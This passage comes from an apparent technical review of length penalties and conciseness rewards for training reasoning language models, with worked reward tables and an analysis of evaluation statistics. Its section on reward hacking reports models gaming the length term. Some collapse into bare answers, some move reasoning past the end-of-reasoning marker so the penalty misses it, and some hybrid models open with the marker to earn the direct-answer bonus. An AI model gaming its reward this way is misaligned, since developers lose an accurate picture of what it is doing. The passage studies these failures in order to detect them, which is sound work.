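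These changes controlled the length, but NVIDIA found that alternating between tight and loose settings improved accuracy while keeping responses shorter. In the loose phases, it reduced the penalties and turned the filter back on. The finished model had a higher average score over 21 benchmarks than the original Gemma model and Qwen3.5-4B, and used fewer tokens than either. Those results reflect the whole training process. The report gives no figures for the alternation alone, such as the length of each phase, the strength of the penalties or the accuracy of a run without alternating.

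Li, Duo and colleagues provide better evidence for alternating. Their loops of compression and ordinary training also recovered accuracy. After 20 steps of compression, MiMo-7B-RL needed 15 steps of ordinary training before its accuracy began to recover and 25 before its responses began to lengthen. They attribute the delay to momentum that the optimizer carries over from earlier updates. A developer who waits for accuracy to fall before loosening the penalty should therefore expect accuracy to keep falling for a while.

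## Scoring conciseness and single steps instead of counting tokens

The length terms described so far all count tokens, so they penalize a repeated check as much as an equally long step that solves the problem. The policy has to learn by trial and error which tokens it can drop. Some researchers instead score the content, either by having a second language model judge how concise a response is or by estimating how much each part of the chain contributes to the right answer.

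### A reward model for conciseness

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to score conciseness, using no human labels. They started with DeepMath-103K, a set of hard maths problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. One 72-billion-parameter model wrote a concise version and a redundant version of each solution. Another model of the same size scored each version's conciseness from 0.1 to 1, based on repetition, irrelevant steps and wasted tokens. The researchers kept concise versions only if they scored high and redundant versions only if they scored low. This left 65,878 scored solutions, which they used to fine-tune and validate the smaller model.

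The small model learns whatever preferences the scoring instructions contain. Those instructions give low scores to extra verification, with no exception for a check that catches an error. They also reward low token use, so the score is still partly a length penalty. Because the researchers filtered out the unclear cases, the model was trained on few moderately wordy solutions, which a policy in training probably writes most often.

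The policy later trained on the same 32,939 problems as the reward model, so the experiments don't show how well the reward model scores solutions to problems it hasn't seen. Each problem apparently supplied one concise and one redundant solution, since 32,939 is exactly half of 65,878.

### How the score enters the reward

Wang and colleagues apply the conciseness score only to right answers:

reward = correct × [1 + α × c × (s + d)]

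- "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- c is the conciseness score, from 0.1 to 1.
- s is e^(−step / total steps), which falls from 1 to 0.37 over the training run.
- d is e^(pass rate), which ranges from 1 on problems the policy never solves to 2.72 on those it always solves.
- α sets the overall weight. It was 1 for the main model, Qwen2.5-7B.

In the group of four, the pass rate is 0.75, so d is 2.12. The table shows the rewards at the start of training, with illustrative conciseness scores.

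| Response | c | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, 2,000 tokens) | 0.9 | 3.81 | +1.17 |
| B (right, 4,000) | 0.6 | 2.87 | +0.51 |
| C (right, 8,000) | 0.3 | 1.94 | −0.15 |
| D (wrong, 1,000) | 0.9 | 0 | −1.53 |

D still ranks last, but C gets a negative advantage even though it is correct. The bonus is also so large that A's reward is almost twice C's. A policy that can write like either one therefore gets a higher expected reward by writing like A, even if that nearly halves its chance of being correct.

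The decay of s barely changes this. On a problem the policy always solves, s + d falls only from 3.72 to 3.09 over the whole run. In a group of responses to such a problem, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels α, s and d anyway, leaving only the differences in c.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the reward by changing them and comparing correctness on the validation problems. Replacing the gate with a weighted sum lowered the outcome reward by 9.8%. Removing s lowered it by 3.9%, removing d by 4.9%, and removing both by 8.3%. These results are good evidence for the gate, but they don't test the learned score c, which would have required a run with the same gate and a token count in place of c.

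The paper also claims to prove that the conciseness score makes updates less noisy. But in its derivation, noise is lowest when the score has a negative weight, which would mean penalizing concise answers. By the same formula, any positive weight gives more noise than training without the score.

### The 8.1% gain in accuracy

Average accuracy rose from 39.3% with GRPO trained on correctness alone to 42.5%, with 19.9% fewer tokens. The headline figure of 8.1% is this 3.2-point gain in relative terms.

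| Benchmark | Correctness only | With the conciseness score | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.2% / 536 tokens | 76.0% / 398 | −2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7% / 993 | 6.7% / 917 | 0 |
| OlympiadBench | 39.2% / 777 | 37.7% / 649 | −1.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 42.5% / 794 | 55.0% / 649 | +12.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.8% / 628 | 36.9% / 373 | +7.1 |
| Average | 39.3% / 745 | 42.5% / 597 | +3.2 |

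AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, and the model solved 22 of them instead of 17. Those five extra problems account for 2.5 points of the 3.2-point average gain. Without AMC, the average gain is 0.9 points, and it comes entirely from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell on the two larger maths benchmarks. Any of these differences could be due to chance, so the fairest reading is that accuracy stayed about the same.

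The token reduction is more convincing because responses got shorter on all five benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B, the reward cut tokens by 39.0%, and accuracy rose from 15.9% to 16.4%.

These responses average under 1,000 tokens on every benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B wasn't trained as a reasoning model, and it writes ordinary worked solutions without the long backtracking of DeepSeek-R1's chains. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the score can identify unnecessary text in a chain of 10,000 tokens.

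The score also doesn't guarantee that responses stay long enough. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions, its responses shrank to an average of 107 tokens. Accuracy was 10.9%, compared with 14.3% for the same model after fine-tuning alone. (The Kimi and cosine rewards shrank responses even further, as the next section describes.)

### A general-purpose model as the judge

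A developer can also use an existing model instead of training a reward model. In *ConciseRL*, Dumitru, Peteleaza and colleagues (2025) have a commercial model rate each reasoning chain from 1 to 10 for conciseness, ignoring whether the answer is right. The reward is a tenth of this rating for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. In their illustration, two chains about whether to feed ducks on a frozen pond are both 24 tokens long, so a length penalty would treat them the same, but the direct one gets an 8 and the one full of hedges gets a 5.

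They compared this reward with Arora and Zanette's sigmoid, which also applies only to correct answers but measures length in tokens. This is close to the comparison that Wang and colleagues' paper lacks. The table shows averages over five benchmarks for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, grouped by length.

| Training | Accuracy | Length, relative to untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 100% |
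| Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 49.7% | 44.1% |
| Sigmoid, α = 0.2 | 49.3% | 43.7% |
| Judge: GPT-4.1 mini | 49.3% | 34.4% |
| Sigmoid, α = 0.6 | 43.5% | 34.6% |
| Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 12.4% |
| Sigmoid, α = 0.9 | 23.2% | 13.9% |

At moderate compression, the judge made almost no difference (a lead of 0.4 points in the paper's table, although its text gives 6.0). Under heavy compression, the judge preserved far more accuracy. This is probably because a judge can give full marks to every response without padding, which ends the pressure to shorten, whereas with the sigmoid that pressure continues.

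The choice of judge is in practice a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer has to tune, although Dumitru and colleagues describe their method as free of them. The final length ranged from 12% to 44% of the original depending on the judge. The results also vary by subject and model. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell with all three judges, from 25.8% to between 18.9% and 24.5%. STILL-3, a different 1.5B model, lost about four points of accuracy on average when its outputs were shortened to 26% of their original length.

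### A second model to exploit

A learned conciseness score gives the policy another model to exploit. Wang and colleagues' scoring instructions favor symbols over words and penalize verification, so a policy can raise its score by dropping explanations and checks without finding a more economical solution. The correctness gate limits the damage by requiring a correct final answer, but the reasoning can still get worse.

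The danger is greatest when the judge is also trained on the reward. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write the reasoning, split it into chunks, and rate each chunk's importance from 1 to 5. The length penalty multiplies each chunk's tokens by 5 minus its rating, so a chunk rated 5 adds no penalty and a chunk rated 1 counts four times. All three roles train on the same reward, so the rating role can maximize its reward by giving every chunk a 5, which removes the length penalty. The paper reports responses 11.1% to 39.0% shorter, so the ratings presumably kept some meaning, but nothing in the reward formula prevents them from drifting upward.

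A judge adds a modest cost, and only during training. Dumitru and colleagues query their judge only when an answer is correct, and report a cost of under $9 per run for a 1.5B model. Wang and colleagues run their own 3B judge alongside the policy. Either judge would need more compute for longer chains, because it has to read every token it scores.

### Penalizing only what follows the answer

Penalizing parts of a chain avoids having to judge the whole. The version that takes the least compute penalizes particular words. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for right answers that shrinks with each "wait", "actually" or similar phrase. This needs no second model, but the policy could drop the words and keep re-checking.

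Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, look for the answer itself. Their method, developed at Amazon, has two stages. They first fine-tune the model either on its own shortest right responses or on responses without the summary that usually precedes the final answer. They then train it with GRPO and a penalty equal to the share of tokens that come after the first right answer:

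reward = correctness − λ × (total tokens − tokens up to the first right answer) / total tokens

The penalty covers every token after the right answer first appears, including any summary or restatement. It applies only if the final answer is right. It does not cover earlier tokens, including wrong attempts that the model later corrects. The researchers set λ to 1.

A long start makes the penalty smaller because the penalty is a share of the total. The table shows three correct responses, with correctness worth 1.

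| Total tokens | Right answer first appears after | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 8,000 | 7,500 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The last response scores higher than the first even though it is four times as long. A policy could therefore get a higher reward by finishing its checks before it writes the answer. The penalty could also fall on necessary reasoning because of a chance match, such as when the right answer is 3 and the number 3 appears early in a calculation.

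*Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) addresses the unpenalized part by multiplying the reward for a right answer by two factors. One falls when the model keeps writing after it reaches the answer. The other falls when neighboring steps before the answer are too similar, but it allows some similarity because connected reasoning needs overlap.

The Amazon method's results suggest that the late-answer loophole didn't dominate in a run of 50 updates. Averages over seven benchmarks for Qwen3-8B were:

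| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 8,298 |
| Correctness only, 16,000-token cap | 69.8% | 7,633 |
| Correctness only, 8,000-token cap | 68.6% | 6,337 |
| Amazon method, shortest responses first | 69.0% | 6,349 |
| Amazon method, summaries removed first | 68.7% | 5,925 |

The version without summaries used 29% fewer tokens than the untrained model and lost 1.2 points of accuracy. Its largest loss was on AIME 2025, from 68.5% to 62.4%. A plain cap of 8,000 tokens did almost as well on average, so aiming the penalty at specific tokens helped only slightly. It helped more on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where the method scored 84.2% against the cap's 83.8% and used 35% fewer tokens. On MATH-500, it matched the cap's accuracy with 29% fewer tokens.

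The training did more than remove the text after the answer. On both AIME exams, it gave a better tradeoff between accuracy and length than cutting the untrained model's chains at the first right answer. Wrong responses also got shorter, although the penalty never applied to them. Both results suggest that the policy learned to shorten parts of the reasoning that the reward doesn't target. But the training removed some useful reasoning. Rakotonirina and colleagues observed fewer checks that used a different method, which can catch errors that repeating the same calculation would miss.

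### SWAP and the value of a step

SWAP, short for Step-wise Adaptive Penalization, looks for unproductive reasoning anywhere in the chain. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide each chain into steps of about 350 tokens, with at most 25 steps. After each step k, they calculate

ℓ_k = the average log-probability per token of the right answer, given the prompt and the first k steps

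This number rises toward zero as the policy assigns more probability to the right answer. The gain from step k is g_k = ℓ_k − ℓ_(k−1). In a random sample of steps, only 4% had a gain above 0.5.

If a right response is longer than the median right response in its group, it receives a total penalty of

P = λ × (length − median) / median

Each step pays a share w_k of this penalty, proportional to e^(−g_k / τ), so steps with small gains pay more. The constant τ controls how uneven the shares are. SWAP also rewards progress. The progress reward Δ_k is the amount by which ℓ_k exceeds its highest earlier value, or zero if it doesn't. Together,

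step reward = Δ_k − P × w_k

In the running example, the median correct response has 4,000 tokens and C has 8,000, so P is 1 when λ is 1. Suppose C consists of four steps of 2,000 tokens each, τ is 1, and the answer is a single token to which the policy assigns a 5% probability before any reasoning.

| Step of C | Chance of the right answer afterwards | Gain | Progress reward | Penalty | Step reward |
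|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the problem | 14% | +1.0 | 1.0 | 0.145 | +0.855 |
| Solves it | 82% | +1.8 | 1.8 | 0.065 | +1.735 |
| Checks the result | 74% | −0.1 | 0 | 0.435 | −0.435 |
| Checks it again | 82% | +0.1 | 0 | 0.356 | −0.356 |

An even split would subtract 0.25 from every step. The progress rewards add up to 2.8, the total rise in log-probability, so the policy can't increase them by spreading the same progress over more steps. Zhai and colleagues recommend a reward of this general kind, given at each verified advance, instead of a per-token penalty.

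SWAP standardizes the step rewards over the correct responses in the group. It then adds 0.3 times the sum of the standardized rewards for a token's own step and all later steps to that token's usual advantage for correctness. The opening tokens therefore receive the whole penalty however SWAP divides it, but the division matters later, where the unproductive stretch begins. Before standardization, tokens in C's first check get −0.79, compared with −0.50 under an even split.

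### What the uneven split contributes

Li, Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with several versions of the reward. The table shows averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Length penalty on the whole response | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Progress reward, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Progress reward, fixed penalty per step | 49.1% | 2,250 |
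| Progress reward, penalty split evenly | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |

SWAP reduced length by 64.3% and gained 5.7 points. The progress reward without a length penalty accounted for 4.8 of those points. Much of the shortening isn't specific to SWAP, because ordinary GRPO settled at around 5,500 tokens in the same setup, which capped responses at 12,000.

The comparison with the even split isolates the effect of SWAP's main idea, assigning more of the penalty to unproductive steps. This cut the average response from 4,676 tokens to 3,486, or 25%, at equal average accuracy. SWAP's accuracy was lower on AIME 2025, at 23.3% versus 25.4%, but slightly higher on the other four benchmarks. The comparison covers only one penalty strength. A stronger even penalty would have shortened responses further, but the experiment doesn't show how much that would have lowered accuracy.

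SWAP's lead was smaller on the 7B model. It reached 66.8% with 4,072 tokens, while LASER-D, a variant of the gated bonus described earlier, reached 66.7% with 4,573.

The results depend on how the researchers divide the chain into steps. With steps of 150 tokens instead of 350, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 86.5% to 83.6%. With steps of 650 tokens, AIME 2024 responses grew from 4,915 tokens to 7,658 and accuracy fell from 33.9% to 29.0%. The researchers gave the step rewards a weight of 0.3, and accuracy on the AIME exams dropped sharply when the weight exceeded about 0.4.

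SWAP needs no second model, but the policy has to score the right answer after every step, up to 25 times per response. The gain is also an imperfect measure of a step's importance. A step that rules out a wrong approach may be necessary even if it doesn't make the right answer more likely at that point. A check that confirms a correct result has no gain either, even if checking catches errors in other responses.

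*ThoughtFold* (2026) tests necessity more directly. It removes steps from a correct response, forces the model to answer from the remaining steps, and keeps the shorter chain if the answer is still correct. The model then learns to prefer the shortened chain to the original. This can identify an unnecessary step in the middle of a chain, but every test requires generating a new answer.

SWAP, *ThoughtFold* and the Amazon method all need a known right answer, so they can't shorten advice or essays. A conciseness judge doesn't need one. It could, for example, replace the token count in QGLAS, which already takes its quality score from a learned reward model.

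*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds a penalty to individual tokens where the policy was very unsure what to write next, but only in the part of a correct response that runs past the length of an efficient reference response from the same group. Such uncertain tokens often open a new line of reasoning. *DLER* tried to preserve them, while the newer method leaves them unpenalized only up to the reference length.

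## How models exploit the length term

A combined reward stands in for what the developer wants, which is a correct answer at an acceptable cost. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the stand-in and makes the model worse at the real goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formalize the risk by comparing the proxy reward used in training with the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

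proxy(π) < proxy(π′), but true(π) > true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. In one of their examples, a robot should clean three equally important rooms, but its reward covers only the attic. It scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two would be twice as useful.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can act at random, as language models do, two rewards are always hackable unless one is constant or both rank all policies the same way. Any reward with a length term is therefore hackable with respect to accuracy, meaning that some change in policy would raise the reward and lower accuracy. Training may never produce that change.

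*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, which counts training as reward hacking only if the trained policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. The test is strict if accuracy alone is the true reward, because losing one point of accuracy to save half the tokens would count as hacking. A developer who accepts that trade needs to include token use in the true reward.

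### Length collapse

In a length collapse, responses shrink to almost nothing while the reward keeps rising. Wang and colleagues reported such a collapse when they compared their conciseness reward with older length terms. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on worked solutions, then trained it with GRPO. They averaged their results over five benchmarks.

| Reward | Average | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
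| Correctness only | 15.9% / 697 tokens | 28.8% / 599 | 31.3% / 549 |
| With Kimi's term | 13.3% / 97.5 | 21.4% / 97 | 28.3% / 39 |
| With the cosine reward | 9.5% / 9.1 | 10.0% / 10.5 | 25.8% / 7 |

A nine-token response has room only for an answer. The 9.5% average accuracy is inflated by GPQA, where guessing among four options gets 25% of questions right. On the other four benchmarks, the cosine reward cut average accuracy from 12.1% to 5.5%.

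An example from Qwen2.5-7B shows how a model can raise its reward by leaving out its working. The problem asks for all solutions of x² / (x − 3)² ≥ 0. After training on correctness alone, the model works through the numerator and denominator and concludes that every number except 3 is a solution. After training with the cosine reward, it writes only the boxed answer, which is correct and so earns the full reward for correctness plus any bonus for brevity. Leaving out the working raises the total reward as long as the brevity bonuses outweigh the reward lost to additional wrong answers.

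Wang and colleagues call this rote memorization, but the example doesn't establish that, because a ratio of two squares is never negative and a model could solve the problem in one step. The benchmark scores are better evidence that the model lost the ability to reason.

This collapse under the cosine reward is odd. With Yeo and colleagues' original settings, a wrong answer of ten tokens scores about −10 and longer wrong answers score better, so a model that is usually wrong should write more. Wang and colleagues don't report their settings, but their printed formula swaps the endpoints, as the original paper's does. If they used that formula with the original constants, a wrong answer would score 0 at length zero and −10 at the limit, so a weak model would score best by stopping immediately. The collapse may therefore reflect an error in the comparison more than a weakness of the cosine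 reward.

With Kimi's length term, rewards differ only by length when every answer in a group is wrong. A model that solves a sixth of its test problems probably produces many such groups.

Without the initial fine-tuning, Llama scored 9.4% using 2,763 tokens when trained on correctness alone, and 10.0% using 23 tokens when trained with Kimi's length term. Its written reasoning had produced almost no right answers, so dropping it didn't lower accuracy. But a model that no longer writes out its reasoning can't easily learn to reason better.

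All these figures come from one team's runs of rival methods, on models that had never learned long reasoning. The effect was much milder on Qwen2.5-7B, where the cosine reward gave 33.7% accuracy with 463 tokens, while rewarding correctness alone gave 39.3% with 745 tokens. The team's own method adds a learned conciseness score only when the answer is right, and it kept Llama's responses at 425 tokens. Delaying the penalty, as the Kimi team did, should also help, because fewer groups would then lack a right answer.

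### Training collapse

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with ALP, which scales the length penalty by pass rate, the reward and the response length both fell sharply. They call this training collapse. It isn't reward hacking, which would have raised the reward. Their only evidence is one training curve, and they report no benchmark results for that run.

A likely cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which scales ALP's length penalty up to full strength when every answer in a group is wrong. With ALP's original β and eight responses per group, shortening those answers from 600 tokens to 10 raises the reward by less than 0.00001. If the habit of answering briefly then spreads to problems the policy could have solved, each percentage point of accuracy lost lowers the reward by 0.01. Wang and colleagues divide by the standard deviation, which is consistent with this explanation,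 but their curve isn't enough to confirm it.

Models with long reasoning collapse too. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward of correctness minus 0.3 × (reasoning tokens / 8,192). The penalty can't exceed 0.3 within the training limit, so every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The last column below shows this reward calculated from the MATH-500 averages. The calculation uses all tokens rather than only reasoning tokens, which slightly overstates the penalty, and leaves out a separate reward for format.

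| Training step | Accuracy | Tokens | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8% | 5,553 | 0.685 |
| 400 | 86.8% | 3,279 | 0.748 |
| 1,200 | 68.0% | 561 | 0.659 |

At step 400, the run looked successful, with 41% fewer tokens and accuracy two points lower. By step 1,200, the policy scored worse than the original model even on the reward it was trained to maximize. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 30% to zero. *Step-GRPO* (2026) shows a similar decline under a fixed penalty, with validation accuracy falling from about 82% to 74% as responses got shorter.

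Models can still exploit a length penalty that applies only to correct answers. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* trained Qwen3-8B with such a penalty, Arora and Zanette's sigmoid, at α = 0.2.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average accuracy, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% / 2,370 tokens | 93.4% / 5,577 | 74.1% / 15,326 | 81.9% |
| Sigmoid, before collapse | 95.4% / 1,323 | 94.2% / 2,874 | 71.9% / 9,266 | 81.9% |
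| Sigmoid, trained for longer | 94.6% / 250 | 86.0% / 507 | 32.1% / 2,037 | 68.5% |
| Penalty on selected groups | 95.5% / 1,114 | 96.0% / 2,990 | 74.4% / 8,714 | 83.4% |

The sigmoid compares correct answers only with each other, so it keeps favoring the shorter ones no matter how short they all become. Long correct answers can also get negative advantages, as the worked examples in *DRPO* show.

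The fix in the table's last row ranks the groups in each batch by pass rate and applies the length penalty only to the top 20%. Because the cutoff is relative, a fifth of the groups are penalized even if the policy has mastered none of the problems. Accuracy held steady through 100 steps, while in the ordinary sigmoid run it began to decline after 40. This result is encouraging, but 100 steps is a short test, since some of Lee and colleagues' runs looked healthy at step 400 and collapsed later.

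### Reasoning that moves into the answer

A policy can also keep all its reasoning and move it to where the length term doesn't count it. Reasoning models usually mark the end of their reasoning with a special token and then write the answer. If the penalty covers only the text before that token, the model can write 7,000 tokens of reasoning after it without any length penalty.

*Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Qualcomm, where the team was training small reasoning models for phones. In early experiments, they penalized only the tokens in the reasoning block. The policy quickly learned to close the block early and continue the same long chain in the final response. This saved no tokens, but accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the problem because the model still did the reasoning.

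They fixed this by counting the whole response. Each prompt states a budget B of 1,000 to 6,000 tokens, and the reward is correctness multiplied by a factor that depends on total length. The factor is 1 up to (1 − m) × B, then falls linearly to 0 at (1 + m) × B. If B is 4,000 and m is 0.25, a correct answer keeps its full reward up to 3,000 tokens, half of it at 4,000, and none from 5,000.

Bondarenko and colleagues say that counting total length closed the loophole, so a reward that subtracts a penalty on total length should close it too. They report that the final model kept the required format and that its responses were about 2.4 times shorter on average, but they don't report how often the policy moved its reasoning before or after the change.

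Hybrid models, which choose for each question whether to reason at length or answer directly, exploit rewards in the same way. Developers often give a higher reward for a correct answer in the direct mode. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* that several methods identify the mode by the first token alone, so a response that opens with the end-of-reasoning marker counts as direct even if reasoning follows. With typical rewards of 2 for a correct direct answer and 1 for a correct reasoned one, a model can double its reward by writing the marker first and then reasoning as usual.

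Gan and colleagues found clear signs of this in the first training stage of AutoThink, an earlier hybrid model. On AIME 2024, its supposedly direct answers averaged 10,845 tokens and its reasoned ones 11,976. AdaptThink, another hybrid model, used one length cap for all direct answers in training, but those answers still averaged 4,076 to 6,549 tokens on the same exam, depending on the settings. A single cap works poorly because a direct answer to a hard question can be longer than a full reasoning chain for an easy one.

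They fix this by setting a separate cap for each question, equal to twice the average length of the text after the marker in the reasoned responses. If that average is 450 tokens, direct answers can be up to 900 tokens long, and anything longer scores −2 even if it's right. Direct answers then averaged 995 tokens on AIME 2024, although the model chose this mode for only 1.7% of its responses there. Fewer than 10% of direct answers on any benchmark contained words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". These words are a reasonable measure here because the reward doesn't depend on them, so the policy has no incentive to avoid them.

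The cap works only if the text after the marker contains no reasoning. If a developer also penalized the length of the reasoning block, the model could move its reasoning into that text, which would raise the cap for direct answers.

### What to log during training

A falling total reward reveals a training collapse, but the total rises in length collapse and moved reasoning just as it does in useful shortening. Its separate parts usually show the difference:

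| | Total reward | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful shortening | rises | steady or rises | fall | steady |
| Length collapse | rises | falls or lags | fall to almost none | few |
| Training collapse | falls | falls | fall | vary |
| Moved reasoning | rises | steady | fall | rise |

Developers should log each term of the reward separately. By the calculation above, the combined reward in Lee and colleagues' run rose by 0.063 in the first 400 steps, even though correctness fell by 0.020, because the length penalty shrank by 0.083. Developers should also log raw token counts, because a relative length term such as Kimi's can stay flat while response length collapses. If the lengths of right answers are evenly spread, their length scores average about zero whether the answers are long or short.

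Accuracy needs to be measured separately for easy and hard problems. In the sigmoid run on Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from the original model's by 0.8 points on GSM8K and 42 points on AIME. A developer who tracked only grade-school problems like those in GSM8K would have seen a 90% saving in tokens with almost no loss of accuracy.

Reasoning and answer lengths also need separate counts. Lee and colleagues define a collapse as reasoning below about 500 tokens, with accuracy at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps. But the runs they mark as collapsing still averaged between 832 and 1,634 total tokens when they collapsed. Either they judged collapse mainly by accuracy, or much of the text was in the final answer, which their length term didn't count.

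The share of responses that show no working is a more direct sign of length collapse than average length, which a few very long responses can keep high. A response should count only if its reasoning block is empty and its answer contains nothing but the final result, because a policy that has moved its reasoning into the answer also leaves the block empty.

Lee and colleagues found an early sign of collapse in the share of groups where every response gets the same reward. This share stayed below 35% in stable runs, but in runs that collapsed it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. When the reward depends only on correctness, the share also rises as the model learns to solve more problems reliably. A length term gives correct responses of different lengths different rewards, so a rise is more worrying when the reward includes one. The thresholds come from a single 1.7-billion-parameter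 model, and other models may need different ones.

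## How far accuracy survives shorter reasoning

A training run can avoid collapse and still produce a model that solves a few percent fewer problems. Papers on shorter reasoning often call this "comparable accuracy" because the two averages are close. The strength of that claim depends on what the researchers compared and how small a loss their test could detect.

### What a no-loss claim has to show

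Reinforcement learning can raise accuracy and shorten responses even without a length penalty, so to isolate the penalty's effect, researchers need a control model trained the same way without it. They also need to compare the shortened model with the model from before reinforcement learning, because the control can be less accurate than that original, and developers need to know whether shortening the responses has lowered accuracy overall.

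The tests should include unfamiliar problems and hard ones, where length penalties usually reduce accuracy most. According to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), some AIME 2024 problems appear in pre-training data, and some models can complete half of them from memory. A model that has partly memorized a problem may need little reasoning to solve it, which would make shortening look safer than it is. The review recommends comparing older benchmarks with newer ones and repeating experiments outside the Qwen family, which includes most of the small models in this field.

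A claim that accuracy stayed the same also needs a numerical margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends declaring the largest acceptable loss before the experiment, then checking that the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy excludes any larger loss. Suppose the margin is 2 points and accuracy falls by 0.5. An interval from −1.5 to +0.5 supports the claim, while one from −9 to +8 doesn't. A significance test would find no significant difference in either case, so that result may only mean that the evaluation was too small.

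### The error on a 30-question exam

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy score with one answer per question:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. On a 30-question AIME test set, a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 18 points either way.

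Testing two models on the same questions makes the comparison more precise if they tend to miss the same questions. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also 9.1 points. A real loss of 5 points is about half a standard error, and a test at the usual 5% level would detect it only about 9% of the time.

Sampling several answers per question removes only some of this error. Miller splits the variance into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the model's random sampling. With K answers per question,

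variance = (variance between questions + sampling variance / K) / n

In his example, difficulty is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes the two variances 1/12 and 1/6. On 30 questions, this gives:

| Answers per question | Standard error (points) | From sampling alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 5.3 | 0 |

The error in the last column applies to claims about those 30 problems, and the error in the middle column applies to claims about competition problems in general. This is why *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats each problem, rather than each answer, as the unit in its significance tests, even though it draws 50 answers per problem.

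Scores vary between repeated tests about as much as the formulas predict. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), one model's scores on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across 16 tests, each with eight answers per question. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), scores based on a single answer per question varied by up to 15% across 20 runs. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) recommends at least 64 answers per question, because even 16 leave a spread of several points. Many papers on length penalties report gains or losses of one or two points on AIME, which can easily be due to chance.

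### How small a loss a benchmark can rule out

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, works out how many questions a claim needs. He studies models compressed by storing their weights less precisely, but the statistics apply to any two similar models:

questions = 6.18 × disagreement / margin²

Disagreement is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The formula assumes that the models are truly equal, and gives an 80% chance of showing that the new one is no worse than the margin allows. (Singh uses it to show that two models are equivalent in both directions, for which it gives only a 60% chance. An 80% chance would take about 39% more questions.)

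If two models disagree on 10% of questions, ruling out an accuracy loss of more than 2 points requires 1,546 questions. At that rate, the 500 problems of MATH-500 are enough to rule out losses above about 3.5 points, and the 30 problems of AIME losses above about 14. Reasoning models probably disagree more often, since sampling makes even a single model's answers vary between runs. Using several answers per question would reduce the number of questions needed.

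Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found no case where researchers had set in advance how large a difference would still count as a match. Models with the same accuracy can also get different questions right, as they did in 128 of 145 comparisons where accuracy was exactly equal.

In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) tested whether their method for shortening reasoning preserves accuracy. The method adds single tokens for common phrases in reasoning, such as "let us verify", and fine-tunes the model to use them. It shortens chains by 8.1% without a length reward. They ran three models of 30 to 70 billion parameters five times on each of five benchmarks, with an equivalence margin of 2 points. Of the 15 comparisons, 3 showed equivalence, 11 were inconclusive, and 1 showed a real loss. On AIME, the 90% intervals extended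 4 to 10 points either side of the result.

Accuracy fell most clearly on MATH-500, where a 70-billion-parameter model dropped from 78.1% to 74.8%. A control model given the same fine-tuning without the new tokens scored 75.2%, so nearly all of the loss came from the fine-tuning rather than the shorter encoding.

### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota varied the strength of several length terms under otherwise matched training, then plotted accuracy against average response length. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with five methods:

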